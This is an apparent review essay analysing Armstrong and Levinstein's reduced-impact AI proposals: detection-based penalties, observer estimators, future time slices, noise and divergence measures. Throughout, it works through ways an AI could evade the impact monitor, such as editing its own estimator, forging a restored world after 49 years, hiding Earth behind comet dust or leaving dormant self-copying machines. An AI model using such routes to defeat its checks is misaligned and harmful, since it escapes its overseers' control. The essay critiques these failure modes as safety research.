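Armstrong's second answer was that even if P were omniscient, P′ would still estimate P's output from a limited perspective. That doesn't help much, because P′ would account for P's omniscience and predict that P would detect every plan.

 That doesn't help much, because P′ would know that P was omniscient and would expect it to detect every plan.

Barnett also distrusted measures that only a superintelligence can calculate, because people couldn't check them. R fits this description. No designer can say whether P's ratio for a given plan would be 2 or 2,000, and if P′ underestimated the ratio, nobody could tell from its estimate.

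Armstrong and Levinstein can answer part of this. They point out that U = u − μR makes the AI relatively transparent, because u can be simple and the intention behind R is clear, so people can understand what the AI is aiming at even if they can't do the calculations. Designers could also test P′ on smaller problems by having it predict the verdict of an observer with a thousand times its computing power, then running that observer and comparing. Good results would show that P′ can predict somewhat stronger reasoners, but designers would still have to trust that it can predict one with unlimited computing power.

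### When the AI can change its own estimator

An ordinary utility function depends on the state of the world. If u counts paperclips, an AI that reprogrammed itself to believe there were more paperclips would score no higher on u, because the number of paperclips would not change. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in their list of known issues that R is different, because the AI calculates it with its own module. They ask what happens if the AI modifies itself and changes P′.

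Suppose that on Monday the AI could edit P′ so that from Tuesday it estimated every ratio as 1. If Monday's P′ judges the whole plan, including both the edit and a later takeover, it will predict that P would detect the takeover, and the penalty will stop the AI from making the edit. This is the paper's "meta-argument" that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are too. Armstrong and Levinstein don't find it "fully reassuring". The argument fails if the program defines R as, in effect, "the output of that box over there", because somebody can always physically alter a box. The edit would then lower R directly, so the AI would have an incentive to make it.

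Defining P′ carefully reduces the danger, but a carelessly defined part could be hard to find. In the paper's example, the definition of R leaves out pre-processing, the steps that prepare data for P′. If those steps matter a lot, the AI could keep P′ intact and change the data it receives. Armstrong and Levinstein also cite Omohundro's claim that an agent will try to replace any goal that isn't a utility function. Even if u is stable, adding an unstable R makes U unstable. Armstrong planned to study what such goals become when an agent can rewrite itself, hoping to find a version of low impact that is a proper utility function.

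Naiff and Goel think an AI has a stronger incentive to persuade itself that its plans have low impact than to tamper with its own reward. Tampering with its reward only gives it a good signal, while believing that its plans have low impact also lets it carry them out, which helps with whatever goals it has in the world. They found little research on this problem and considered it as important as the choice of baseline or measure.

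Honest improvements to P′ can also cause problems. If P′ learns better physics, its estimate of what P could detect will change, and plans that used to get a low penalty may get a high one, or the reverse. Naiff and Goel want the AI's idea of low impact to keep matching people's as its model of the world improves. In the 2013 post, Armstrong expected to have to rework his formula to allow reasonable self-improvement.

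### A trained classifier as the observer

The closest thing to P that anyone could run is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. Designers would build a simulated world and run it, say, 10,000 times, with the agent switched on in a random half of the runs. They would save the state of the world at the end of each run and train the classifier to guess from that state whether the agent had been on. Then they would test it on new runs, where random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

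The starting conditions need to vary from run to run. A classifier with the simulator's code and the exact random numbers behind a run could replay that run without the agent and detect any difference, however small.

If the classifier scores 80 per cent on enough new runs, the agent leaves evidence, and the total variation distance between the two sets of outcomes is at least twice the accuracy, minus one, which is 0.6. A better classifier could only raise that lower bound. If the classifier scores 50 per cent, the same rule gives a distance of at least 0, which is true of any two distributions, so the score shows only that this classifier, with this training, found no evidence.

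An unlimited observer can do far better than a practical classifier on the same data. Suppose each run ends with a log of 1,000 binary digits. With the agent off, the digits are coin flips. With the agent on, a good cipher generates them from a secret key of 128 binary digits. No practical classifier will do noticeably better than chance at telling the two cases apart. An unlimited observer can try every key. There are only 2^128 keys but 2^1000 possible logs, so a log of coin flips will almost never match the output of any key, and the observer will be right nearly every time.

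The classifier becomes a less reliable test if designers train the agent to defeat it. The agent then learns to avoid whatever that classifier detects, which may have little to do with having less impact. Fresh classifiers, trained after the agent has finished learning, would give a better test, but even if all of them failed to detect the agent's influence, that would not prove its impact was low.

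Naiff and Goel suggest a different classifier, trained on people's ratings of how much impact an action had. They would train it separately, so that the training doesn't disturb the AI's model of the world. This classifier could ignore harmless traces, which one that detects whether the AI was switched on cannot do. They warn that the AI may learn to manipulate it. The classifier also depends on what the raters notice, and Armstrong expected a capable AI to fool human examiners.

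## The slice of the future that is examined

The observer judges from data, so the designers also have to decide which part of the future it may examine. Armstrong gave two answers in 2013. In his February post, an AI spends an hour making a paperclip in a box before an antimatter bomb destroys the contents. The comparison covers a region F, which begins two hours after the start and has no end.

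In November, in *Reduced impact AI*, he replaced F with S, a one-metre-thick slice containing every point 50 years after the switch event. S covers close to a single moment rather than a stretch of time. Armstrong and Levinstein keep the slice but place it "maybe" 50 years on.

Clocks moving at different speeds run at different rates, so "50 years after" needs a definition. Armstrong counts the years on any clock that drifts freely away from the switch event. A clock that stays on Earth reaches the slice after 50 years. A clock that leaves at once at 80 per cent of the speed of light runs at 60 per cent of the normal rate, so it reaches the slice 67 light-years away, when 83 years have passed on Earth. The slice is therefore curved, and falls later in Earth's calendar the farther it is from Earth. With this definition, all observers agree on where the slice is, however they are moving.

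Armstrong needs S to be a barrier, meaning that no route leads from now to a point 60 years ahead without crossing it. Suppose instead that P could inspect only the Earth in year 50. The AI could keep its factories on the Moon and bring them back in year 51. With a complete slice, the factories are in the data wherever they are. Anything that the AI does to the world of year 60 has to exist in some form in year 50, whether as a machine, a buried capsule or a law that somebody has passed. (Armstrong leaves aside black holes, where things can disappear before their clocks reach 50 years.)

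F is also a barrier, since it contains everything after the second hour. The examination begins after two hours with F and after 50 years with S. Until then, the AI's actions count only through what they leave behind.

### Why the data are noisy

Armstrong assumes classical physics, in which the exact state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time, earlier or later. An observer with exact data could therefore trace events back to the switch. To prevent this, Armstrong makes the positions and velocities slightly uncertain, which he thought would be enough.

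A small error in what P knows about the present can become a large error about the past. Suppose P knows where a pebble drifting through empty space is now, but knows its velocity only to within a millimetre per second. If P traces the pebble back 50 years, the error in its position grows to about 1,600 kilometres. If two spacecraft 100 kilometres apart might have dropped the pebble, P can't tell which one did. On Earth, errors about the past grow much faster, because collisions and weather multiply them.

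The form of the noise, as well as its size, determines what it hides. Suppose each atom's recorded position is wrong by about a millimetre, and the errors are independent. The errors almost cancel over the roughly 10^22 atoms in a one-gram paperclip, so P still gives the position of the whole clip very precisely. But P doesn't show detail much finer than a millimetre, such as tool marks, and it can't be used to reconstruct the past from the jostling of individual atoms. This suits the designers quite well, since a harmless AI leaves most of its traces as heat and fine detail, while a conquest leaves large objects.

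But noise also weakens the barrier. If S were exact and were the same with and without the AI, every later moment would be the same too, because S fixes what follows. With noisy data, two worlds can look alike to P in year 50 and still differ in small ways that grow later. The AI can affect later events only through the slice, but it may be able to do so in ways too fine for the data to show.

The February post had no observer, so F needed no added noise. The AI compared its own forecasts, and Armstrong relied on the AI's inability to calculate chaotic processes exactly.

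### When to look

If P is applied too early, it detects harmless traces of the AI. An hour after the AI finishes its paperclip, the room is still warm and a few centimetres of wire are missing from a spool. A month later, a cleaner may remember a humming noise behind the door. A harmless AI would fail the test at either time.

If P covers too late a date, it may miss real harm. A slice of the world in 1860 would clearly show the forgotten Londoner and anybody he had cheated or injured, while a slice of today's world shows no sign of him. He would therefore fail the test in 1860 and pass it today, although his actions are the same.

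One reader suggested starting the slice an hour after the AI begins, when somebody shakes up the contents of its room, to give the AI less time to misbehave. Armstrong replied that he had chosen 50 years to be sure that no trace of those contents remained. He said the slice could come sooner if the ending were highly destructive, but he wanted to get away from the bombs and antimatter he had proposed earlier. The designers can therefore wait decades for the evidence to fade or destroy it quickly. Waiting is less destructive but gives the AI far longer to act unobserved.

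### Forty-nine years of running wild

The same reader described the most direct way to use that time. A sufficiently advanced AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the world to the state it would have been in if the signal had failed, so P would find nothing odd when examining year 50.

The AI's score can favour this plan. Take μ as 0.1 and the lowest possible penalty as 1, as in the earlier example with likelihood ratios, and suppose that u depends only on whether the paperclip exists during the first year. An AI that quietly made the clip and removed it after a year might have u = 0.99 and a penalty close to 1, and so score 0.89. An AI that took over the planet to guard the clip, and then restored everything perfectly, would have u = 0.999999 and the same penalty, and so score about 0.90. The takeover scores higher because it raises u slightly without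 raising the penalty.

Yudkowsky describes a similar attack in *Low impact*. An AI that cures cancer while minimising its impact might offset the cure by keeping the Earth's annual death statistics unchanged. In both cases the AI returns what the designers measure to its expected value, and what happens to people along the way isn't measured.

Armstrong's main reply was that the restoration would be absurdly difficult. The AI would have to put materials back where they would have been without it, produce 49 years of art and engineering, and create new people and whole societies with false memories of a long past. It would also have to fool an observer more intelligent than itself.

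The task is a little easier than his description suggests. P knows only which histories are plausible, not which one would have followed a failed signal, so the AI can invent any ordinary 49 years. It doesn't have to reproduce the pictures that people would really have painted. But all the invented details must be consistent with each other. The letters have to match the memories, and the wear on the stairs has to match the number of people who supposedly climbed them.

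The way the penalty is calculated also makes forgery risky. In the example, the restored takeover scores better only if its average ratio stays below about 1.1. If a single flaw would let P reach a ratio of a million, the AI must be confident that the chance of any flaw is no more than about one in ten million, even though it can only estimate how the observer reasons.

Armstrong also pointed out that light escapes. Light that leaves Earth a year after the switch event is 49 light-years away by year 50 on Earth, and nothing the AI sends can overtake it. The AI would have to replace that light with images of happy people who never existed. It might surround the solar system with mirrors before it did anything visible, but then it would have to hide the mirrors and the material they were made from. The restoration has to cover most of the region the AI could have affected, and it gets harder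 with distance.

Because S bends, light that leaves after one year crosses it about 1,250 light-years away, where the light is some 650 times fainter than at 49 light-years. Noise could hide a signal that faint. Armstrong suggested giving P coarse data near Earth and increasingly fine data farther away, which he thought would make it "virtually impossible to run amok undetectably".

The reader pointed out that if the noise allows an error of a metre in the position of a star on the other side of the galaxy, it allows a larger one for a person on Earth, so P could hardly distinguish somebody in bed from somebody on the floor beside it. Another problem is that a harmless AI also sends out light. Its processor warms the room, the building gives off slightly more infrared radiation, and sufficiently exact data about deep space could contain enough of that radiation to reveal that the AI had been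 switched on. More exact data about deep space make it easier to detect a conquest, but designers have to stop before the data also reveal a harmless AI.

The reader also found a way for the AI to block the light leaving Earth. In Armstrong's example, a comet is heading for Earth, and the AI supplies coordinates for a laser on the Moon that will destroy it. The AI could choose coordinates that break the comet into a thick cloud of dust around the Earth, hiding the planet from the rest of the universe for 49 years. It would then only have to make the Earth look as if the AI had never been switched on. Such a cloud would normally be evidence that the AI had been switched on, but the penalty ignores whatever follows from the AI's message. Armstrong called this an interesting thought that he would have to consider more. More detailed data from far away protect against a reset only if the AI can't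 use its permitted message to block the view.

### Plans that wait

An AI could avoid having to restore anything by delaying its impact until after the examination. The reader described a subtle version of this, in which the AI changes the odds of some later event, such as the development of other AIs, by too little for P to notice in year 50. The reader proposed examining a second slice in year 60, with the same penalty. The change in odds would then have to go unnoticed in both slices and still cause drastic changes afterwards, which the reader thought highly unlikely.

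Armstrong liked the idea and suggested a thicker slice covering the whole period from year 50 to year 60. Two thin slices would miss a burst of activity that began in year 52 and died away by year 60, but a thick slice would include it.

A thick slice can also give P much more precise data. Measured as time, a metre is how long light takes to travel that distance, about three billionths of a second, so ten years contain nearly 10^17 layers one metre thick. If the errors are independent in each layer, P can average them, which shrinks a one-millimetre error in the position of a stationary atom to about a thirtieth of the atom's width. P could then make out fine detail in any solid object, including the tool marks on a harmless paperclip. Designers who thicken the slice therefore also have to change the noise, or P will end up with nearly the exact data they were trying to avoid.

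Neither change stops an AI that waits longer. Suppose it leaves behind a one-gram machine that can copy itself, and the total mass doubles every year. If the copying starts at once, the machines weigh about a billion tonnes by year 50 and are certain to affect P. If the machine stays dormant until year 50, the thin slice contains only a gram of metal, which could be mistaken for a bolt because its working parts are too small to show up in noisy data. By the end of the thick slice, the mass has grown to about a kilogram. If the machine stays dormant until year 60, both slices contain only the gram. The AI knows how its designers have defined the penalty, so it can choose the start date accordingly.

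Because u is bounded, a later takeover could add little to the score, at most about 0.01 in the example. A one-in-200 chance that P would find a clue with a ratio of 21 is enough to cancel that gain. But a machine that really is below the noise incurs no penalty, so even a gain of 0.01 would justify it.

Another reader imagined the AI communicating with a much later AI through a message that P could not detect. Armstrong agreed that this kind of trade was a problem, but said it required a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway. His reply deals with the message but not with the sleeping machine, which needs no help from another AI.

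Extending the slice forever, as F does, would catch plans in which the AI waits before acting. The reader who proposed the second slice thought that the uncertainty in S made this virtually impossible, and suggested a compromise in which P needs less certainty as time passes. But if evidence lost half its weight every ten years after year 60, a trace in year 260 would count for about a millionth as much as one in year 60, and a patient AI would only have to wait a little longer.

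It would be better to remove the AI's reason for waiting by having u stop counting before the slice ends, so that nothing later can raise the AI's score. If the goal is for the patient to be healthy in year 5, the AI has no reason to leave a machine that wakes in year 60. This doesn't prevent the 49-year attack, because in that case the AI gains during the years before the slice, and a goal that ends in year 5 leaves it 45 years to clean up.

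### One hour, outside the box

Christiano had suggested a version without that gap in 2012, in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The penalty covers the whole world outside the AI's box, but only for the next hour. Every action the AI takes passes through a switch, and a quantum measurement decides whether the switch lets the actions take effect. The penalty is the distance between the probability distributions for the outside world in the two cases, and what happens inside the box doesn't count. After 30 minutes somebody shreds the contents of the box, apart from one small piece of memory that holds the answer. When the hour is over, people take out the memory and read the answer. The answer may then change the world a great deal, but the penalty no longer applies.

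Under this rule the AI can't disrupt the outside world and clean up afterwards, because the penalty applies there from the first minute. It could still send out "minions" that wait until the hour is over to act. Christiano thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect outside the box. To deal with anything that stayed inside, he suggested mixing random bits into every component of the computer and bringing the residue out before the hour ended. Everything from the box except the answer then has to pass through the examined region, much as everything has to cross S.

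Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal amounted to giving the AI a goal that ignores everything after the next hour, limiting the length of its answer, and blowing up the rest of the computer. As far as he could tell, none of the safety came from the impact measure. Christiano answered with an AI that has an hour to maximise the chance of receiving a reward signal. It might break out of the box and kill everyone to get the signal, and only the impact penalty gives it a reason not to. Another reader gave the less dramatic example of an AI that hacks into supercomputers to do more thinking before the deadline.

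So the measure adds protection, but only during the hour. Afterwards the protection comes from the short-lived goal and the shredder, as Yudkowsky suspected. Christiano didn't claim much more than this. He called the scheme a formal way of saying "stay in the box", and had already said that good hardware containment would achieve similar gains. He also doubted that designers could define "the next hour" or "the inside of the box" precisely enough for an AI.

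### Which of the numbers matter

The slice has to be a barrier without gaps, because the AI's effects could pass through any gap undetected. It also has to be noisy, because exact data would reveal that any AI had been switched on. It should end after the AI's goal stops counting.

No such argument supports the figure of 50 years. Armstrong offered it as an example, and nobody has calculated how long the traces of a shaken room take to fade. Changing the figure to 40 or 60 would make little difference, because an AI that can forge a world or hide a sleeping machine could do so for either date.

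The amount of noise and the thickness of the slice are also arbitrary, but a bad choice of either does more damage. If designers stretch the slice from a metre to ten years without changing the noise, P goes from missing the marks on a paperclip to detecting its individual atoms. They could put a harmless program in place of the AI and adjust the date, thickness and noise until P could barely detect the program. This would keep harmless programs from failing the test, but it wouldn't show whether a dormant machine could pass.

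## How the evidence is counted

Once P has its data, the designers need a rule that computes a single number, R, from the comparison. Armstrong proposed several such rules between 2012 and 2015, alone and with Levinstein, and two of them can give values of R that differ by a factor of a billion for the same plan. All of them start from p(g), the probability that P gives to some future data g if the signal arrived, and q(g), the probability if the gas blocked the signal.

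### Adding up the gaps

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with the average gap between the two:

R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

The vertical bars drop the minus sign, so a gap counts the same in either direction. Suppose Alice would have beaten Bob in an election with probability 0.9, and the AI lowers that to 0.5. The gap is −0.4 for Alice and +0.4 for Bob, so the average with the bars is 0.4. Naiff and Goel print the formula without the bars, which makes the two gaps cancel and gives an average of 0.

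Armstrong and Levinstein want R to equal 0, which is the right ideal because R is 0 only if p and q agree on every possible future. Problems arise when R is above 0. A slice of the whole world could contain an enormous variety of data, and each possible set of data is extremely improbable.

Suppose that if the AI runs, there are 2^100 possible futures (about 10^30), all equally likely and all full of its machines. If it doesn't run, there are another 2^100 equally likely futures, none of which contains a machine. Each future has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31 in one case and zero in the other. The gap between those probabilities is therefore about 8 × 10^-31 whichever future arrives, and so is the average gap. A takeover that anyone could recognize at a glance would incur almost no penalty.

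If designers set μ to 10^30 to compensate, the penalty for this takeover would be about 0.8. But the penalty would be less than a thousandth for a takeover that left 2^110 possible futures, and about 800 for one that left 2^90. The formula should measure how much the possible futures differ from the off-world, but it measures how many there are.

The averaging causes this, because it multiplies each tiny gap by another tiny number, p(g). The remedy is to add up the gaps without weighting them and halve the total. Statisticians call the result the total variation distance:

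TV = ½ Σ |p(g) − q(g)|

The Σ means "add up over every possible g". In the example, the futures with machines and the futures without them each contribute 1 to the sum. TV is half the sum, so it is 1, its highest possible value. If the two forecasts are identical, TV is 0.

Armstrong had come close to this earlier. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* adds up the same gaps over all worlds "for some reasonable weights". Equal weights give the total variation distance (TV), apart from the scale, while weights proportional to probability bring back the fault. *The mathematics of reduced impact* mentions two distances between distributions. The L1 norm is the sum of the gaps, or twice TV, and Armstrong thought it seemed appropriate. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, and he thought it had "more pleasing properties". But squaring makes tiny gaps far smaller, and in the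 example the L2 distance is only about 10^-15.

The same fault affects the paper's version of Armstrong's 2012 idea of grouping together worlds that agree on a huge number of measurements. Each group forms a cell V, and the penalty is the largest gap for any cell:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the cells easily outnumber the particles in the reachable universe. They count this as a strength, since the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once. But the largest gap can't exceed the largest probability, and more cells mean less probability for each. Each added measurement that comes out high or low like an independent coin toss splits every cell into two equal halves, which halves the penalty R. A takeover that fixed all the measurements at set values would still produce a large gap, but one that let them fluctuate would incur almost no penalty. Adding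 up the gaps instead of taking the largest fixes this formula too.

### What the total variation distance tells an observer

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the AI runs, and 50 years later P sees the data and guesses whether it ran. P's best strategy is to answer "on" when p(g) > q(g) and "off" otherwise. For each g, the probability that g occurs and P guesses right is half the larger of p(g) and q(g). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Over all g, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, so P guesses right with probability ½(1 + TV).

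A distance of 0 means that P does no better than the coin, and a distance of 1 means that it is always right. In the example of the friend who may have stayed in your flat, the towel is damp 90 per cent of the time if she stayed and 10 per cent if she did not. The two probabilities differ by 0.8 for a damp towel and by 0.8 for a dry one, so TV is 0.8 and the best guesser is right 90 per cent of the time. A more intelligent guesser could not do better if the towel is the only clue. The earlier rule for interpreting a trained classifier's score follows from the formula ½(1 + TV). Christiano chose the quantum counterpart of this measure, the trace distance, for his scheme in which the penalty covers the world outside the box for one hour.

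The total variation distance also turns up inside another of the paper's formulas, which measures how much it matters to know whether the AI ran:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is any rule from a large set of rules for scoring futures, and S (not the slice in this formula) is any collection of other facts about the world. The AI looks for the rule and the facts for which learning X changes the expected score the most. If the facts are left out and the set consists of every rule that gives scores between 0 and 1, the largest change is exactly TV. It comes from the rule that gives 1 to every future with p(g) larger than q(g) and 0 to the rest.

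That rule scores only traces of the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein would exclude rules that depend directly on X. They want the set to contain more or less everything people may care about, plus other rules in case they have overlooked a weakness. They suggest that a superintelligence could pick a class of rules likely to include the ones people have. If the set is small, harmless traces matter less. But somebody then has to choose the set, which comes close to specifying human values, and the designers had hoped to avoid that.

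As a penalty, TV cannot exceed 1. In a comment on the February 2013 post, a reader suggested that an AI could take over the world discreetly and so remain closer to the off-world than if it had done so blatantly. Armstrong answered that the AI itself would have no doubt about which world it was in, and that the world without a takeover was "in no way" closer to the discreet takeover than to the blatant one. The reader replied that this depended on how R added up the worlds. If R is TV, Armstrong is right, because the AI can distinguish the future after either takeover from the off-world with certainty, so both get a distance of 1.

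Even a harmless paperclip gets a distance of 1 if a dated entry in a laboratory notebook proves that the AI made it. Once an observer can be certain that the AI was switched on, more evidence doesn't increase the distance. The measure therefore gives an AI that expects such an entry no reason to avoid larger effects.

Another reader warned that if R measured the overlap between distributions, it could be low even when the AI was running a small risk of an enormous impact. A plan with one chance in a thousand of ending in a takeover has a TV of about 0.001. If μ is 1, the penalty is also about 0.001, so the AI will accept the risk to raise u by 0.002. Designers can raise μ to 10, for a penalty of about 0.01, but then a 5 per cent chance that somebody notices a harmless clip carries a penalty of 0.5.

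### The average likelihood ratio

The formula in *Reduced impact AI* is the average of the likelihood ratio p(g)/q(g). It has no upper limit, so a takeover that leaves overwhelming evidence receives a larger penalty than a paperclip in a notebook. The average depends on whether the AI is on or off while the data accumulate.

Suppose first that the AI is on and behaves as P expects. Each g then arrives with probability p(g), and the average ratio is

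Σ p(g) × p(g)/q(g) = Σ p(g)²/q(g) = 1 + Σ (p(g) − q(g))²/q(g)

The last step follows from expanding the square. Each term becomes p²/q − 2p + q, and since the p's and the q's each add up to 1, the sum is Σ p²/q − 1. Statisticians call this sum the chi-squared divergence of p from q. It can't be negative, because each term is a square divided by a probability. The average, Σ p²/q, is therefore at least 1, and equals 1 only if the two forecasts are identical. This is why a perfectly hidden AI had a penalty of 1 in the earlier likelihood-ratio example.

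If the AI is off, each g occurs with probability q(g). The average ratio is then the sum of q × p/q, which is the sum of the p's, or 1 (less if some futures are possible only with the AI). This is true whatever the AI would have done, so averaging over futures with the AI off can't work as a penalty. Armstrong's formula correctly averages over the futures that would follow from the AI's own action.

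The average can still fall below 1 if the AI does something that P doesn't expect. Suppose P believes that your friend leaves a damp towel on 90 per cent of her visits, but this time she dries it. P gives a dry towel a probability of 0.1 if she stayed and 0.9 if nobody did, so the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11. She therefore gets a lower penalty than a friend whose visit changed nothing. The formula then favours an AI that only looks absent over one that really is absent. A penalty that also used the inverse ratio, q/p, would penalise her for drying the towel, which has an inverse ratio of 9. The dark kitchen has a probability of 98 per cent if nobody stayed and, as far as P knows, 80 per cent if she did, so its inverse ratio is about 1.2. Multiplied together, the two inverse ratios give about 11.

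Rare traces cause a more serious problem. Suppose the AI makes its clip and there is one chance in a million that somebody takes a photograph through the door. The photograph is 10^9 times as probable if the AI ran as if it did not. In every other case the ratio is about 1. The average is then

(10^-6 × 10^9) + (about 1 × 1) ≈ 1,001

With μ at 0.1, the penalty for this plan is about 100, so the AI will never make the clip, although an observer using P would detect the AI in only one case in a million. The total variation distance for the same plan is one in a million, about a billionth of the average ratio.

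Taking the logarithm of the ratio before averaging gives a much smaller number. The natural logarithm measures evidence in nats. A ratio of 1 is 0 nats, a ratio of about 2.7 is 1 nat, and a ratio of 10^9 is 20.7 nats. The photograph contributes 10^-6 × 20.7 nats, and the other cases subtract about 10^-6, because the absence of a photograph is very slight evidence that the AI was off. The expected log ratio, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is therefore about 2 × 10^-5 nats.

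The logarithm also scales better with the amount of data. Suppose a slice contains 1,000 independent clues, each with an average ratio of 1.01. Averages of independent ratios multiply, so the average for the whole slice is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. For 2,000 clues, it is about 440 million. The expected log ratios are about 0.005 nats each and add, giving 5 nats for 1,000 clues and 10 for 2,000. So if R is the average ratio, a weight μ that suits one amount of data will be badly wrong for another.

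The designers should not always prefer the logarithm. Replace the photograph with one chance in a million that the AI seizes the planet, and suppose that a seized planet is also 10^9 times as probable with the AI as without it. The probabilities are unchanged, so the average ratio is again about 1,001 and the expected log ratio about 2 × 10^-5. The average ratio is absurdly high for a photograph but reasonable for a takeover. The expected log ratio is reasonable for a photograph, but it would let the AI risk a takeover to raise u by a ten-thousandth. To distinguish the two plans, a formula must use more than p and q. It must also take account of what the futures contain, as the formula with scoring rules does.

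### Why the standard measure is infinite for whole worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a different reason. In that part of the paper they compare forecasts of whole worlds, including the wire and the gas, instead of noisy data from a slice. Any world in which the gas blocked the signal has some probability given ¬X but none given X, so the ratio involves division by zero. Its logarithm is infinite, and so is the average over the off-world. The same happens in the other direction, since a world in which the signal arrived has no probability given ¬X.

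The AI gets an infinite penalty whatever it does after it starts, whether it takes over, makes a paperclip or does nothing. This is an extreme case of the uniform penalty that Yudkowsky warns about in *Low impact*.

The paper suggests looking for a measure with an upper limit among the Bregman divergences, a family that includes the squared L2 distance. It adds that whether this will work "remains to be seen". An upper limit removes the infinity, but the two forecasts still have no world in common, so TV, which has an upper limit, equals 1 for every plan. The squared L2 distance is close to 0 for every plan unless the AI makes one exact arrangement of the world's particles likely, which even a takeover wouldn't do.

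In 2012 Armstrong considered measuring an AI's impact by the length of the description needed to get from a forecast of the world with the AI off to a forecast with it on. A short description would presumably mean that the AI had changed little. But he saw that the shortest description might just be the AI's source code and the fact that it was switched on, which is just as short for an AI that conquers the planet as for one that makes a paperclip. He suggested requiring much shorter descriptions and allowing them to lose some detail, but did not say how much.

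Using a slice solves the problem more simply. By year 50, the noisy data don't include the wire or the gas, and nothing in them completely rules out either case. Every g then has a nonzero probability both with and without the AI, so the expected log ratio is finite. The infinity is a good reason not to compare whole worlds, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence still works for data from a slice.

### How much data the observer needs

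Since an observer with the entire slice might detect any AI, Armstrong and Levinstein ask how much of it P would have to see. They let ρ be a share between 0 and 1, and g^ρ a random selection of that share of the data. The penalty is

R = min over ρ { E′( P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) ) > 10, or E′( P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) / P(g^ρ | X, b) ) > 10 }

In words, R is the smallest share of the data for which the average ratio, or the average inverse ratio, exceeds 10. They admit that the figure of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. (They also give a version for an AI that sends a permitted message, which treats the message as already known.)

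The idea is that an AI that optimises the world will leave traces everywhere, so a small sample will expose it, while a restrained AI will leave few traces. But R then has the wrong sign in U = u − μR. A larger R means that P needs more data to detect the AI, so subtracting μR penalises an AI for being harder to detect.

Suppose P needs 10^-15 of the data to detect a takeover, a tenth to detect a paperclip and half to detect an AI that does nothing. With μ at 1, the takeover scores 0.999999, the paperclip scores 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, and doing nothing scores −0.5, so the AI has a reason to make itself easy to detect. If the AI is so well hidden that even the whole slice wouldn't bring the average to 10, no share qualifies and the minimum doesn't exist. Mathematicians usually treat the minimum of an empty set as infinite, which would give the best-hidden AI an infinite penalty.

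Setting the penalty to 1/ρ fixes the problem and matches the paper's evident intention. The penalty is then 10^15 for the takeover, 10 for the paperclip and 2 for doing nothing. With μ at 0.01, the paperclip scores 0.89, doing nothing scores −0.02, and the takeover scores about minus ten trillion. An infinite ρ gives a penalty of 0, as it should. This penalty also has no upper limit, which is the paper's stated aim for R, whereas a share can never exceed 1.

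Using the average ratio causes a second fault. The photograph exists with probability one in a million, and a sample of share ρ includes it with probability ρ, so the average ratio for the sample is about 1 + 1,000ρ, which reaches 10 when ρ is about 0.009. According to the formula, P needs less than 1 per cent of the data, yet in all but one case in a million P could read the entire slice and learn almost nothing.

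The inverse ratio in the formula, q/p, rarely makes a difference, because it matters only when the AI behaves unexpectedly, like the friend who dried the towel. When the AI is on and behaves as P expects, each g occurs with probability p, so the average of q/p is at most 1, far below 10.

### The digits of e

Armstrong worked out the sampling test with Yudkowsky and posted it in 2014, a year before the paper. It has neither the wrong sign nor the average ratio. The test involves two computers in similarly shielded rooms. One runs a paperclip-making AI, again called Clippy. The other runs run-e, a simple program that lists the digits of e, which somebody deletes soon afterwards. The same kind of noisy switch decides whether each program starts.

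Fifty years later, a hypothetical superintelligence draws random pieces of data about the universe, one at a time, and keeps a running likelihood ratio for whether Clippy started. It stops when the ratio reaches 90 to 1 in either direction. It does the same for run-e. Clippy has reduced impact if the superintelligence would expect to need the same amount of evidence for both.

Armstrong uses ratios, which leave out prior beliefs, because the designers can't be sure that the two switches have exactly the same chance of working.

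A threshold of 90 also limits false alarms, in which the observer concludes that the AI ran when it was off. When the AI is off, the ratio averages at most 1, so it can reach 90 in at most one case in 90. If it did so more often, those cases alone would bring the average above 1. The limit applies however long the observer keeps drawing data. The paper's threshold of 10 allows false alarms in up to one case in ten.

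Suppose that Clippy has filled the planets with factories, and that each random piece of data gives on average 10^-3 nats of evidence that Clippy ran. The superintelligence needs a ratio of 90, or 4.5 nats, so if the pieces are independent, it needs about 4.5 / 10^-3 = 4,500 of them. Run-e gave off a little radiation from a shielded room. Each piece of data might give 10^-20 nats of evidence that Run-e ran, so detecting it would take about 4.5 × 10^20 pieces, 10^17 times as many as detecting Clippy.

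These figures are rough because pieces of data from the same world are not independent. After a few samples have landed in paperclip factories, another adds little evidence. But the gap is so wide that the approximation hardly matters.

Comparing Clippy with run-e makes several arbitrary choices matter less. If the threshold were 10, or 2.3 nats, the two counts would be 2,300 and 2.3 × 10^20, which differ by the same factor. More noise in the data, or a later date, would usually make both programs harder to detect. The reference program also gives the penalty a natural scale. Without it, the penalty 1/ρ would be astronomical for every plan, because Earth alone contains about 10^50 atoms and even 4.5 × 10^20 samples are a minute share of the slice. Nobody would know how small to make μ. If R is instead run-e's sample count divided by Clippy's, it is 1 for an AI as hard to detect as run-e and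 10^17 for the factories.

Armstrong's first version of the set-up with the paperclip and the antimatter bomb, in 2013, had a second box, identical but without an AI, for comparison and calibration. He dropped it because it didn't seem necessary, but said he might put it back. The 2014 test includes a second box again, with a trivial program inside.

Two details need care. Armstrong first says that there should be "no more evidence" of Clippy than of run-e, and then asks for equal amounts. Taken literally, the second version would fail an AI that was harder to detect than run-e, and it would have to leave extra traces in order to pass. The first version is the sensible one. (A limit of this kind still passes any harm that leaves less evidence than run-e does.)

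The hardware also affects the amount of evidence. For very faint traces, the evidence per sample grows with the square of the trace's strength. If Clippy's processor gives off twice as much heat as run-e's, each sample contains about four times as much evidence, and the superintelligence needs only about a quarter as many samples. Clippy would then fail the test without having touched anything. The designers should therefore run both programs on identical machines and make the reference program use its processor as heavily as the AI does.

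Armstrong used random sampling again in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (July 2015), as a source of evidence for an AI that has to help aim a laser. He states explicitly that the sampling is a theoretical process that the AI cannot physically affect.

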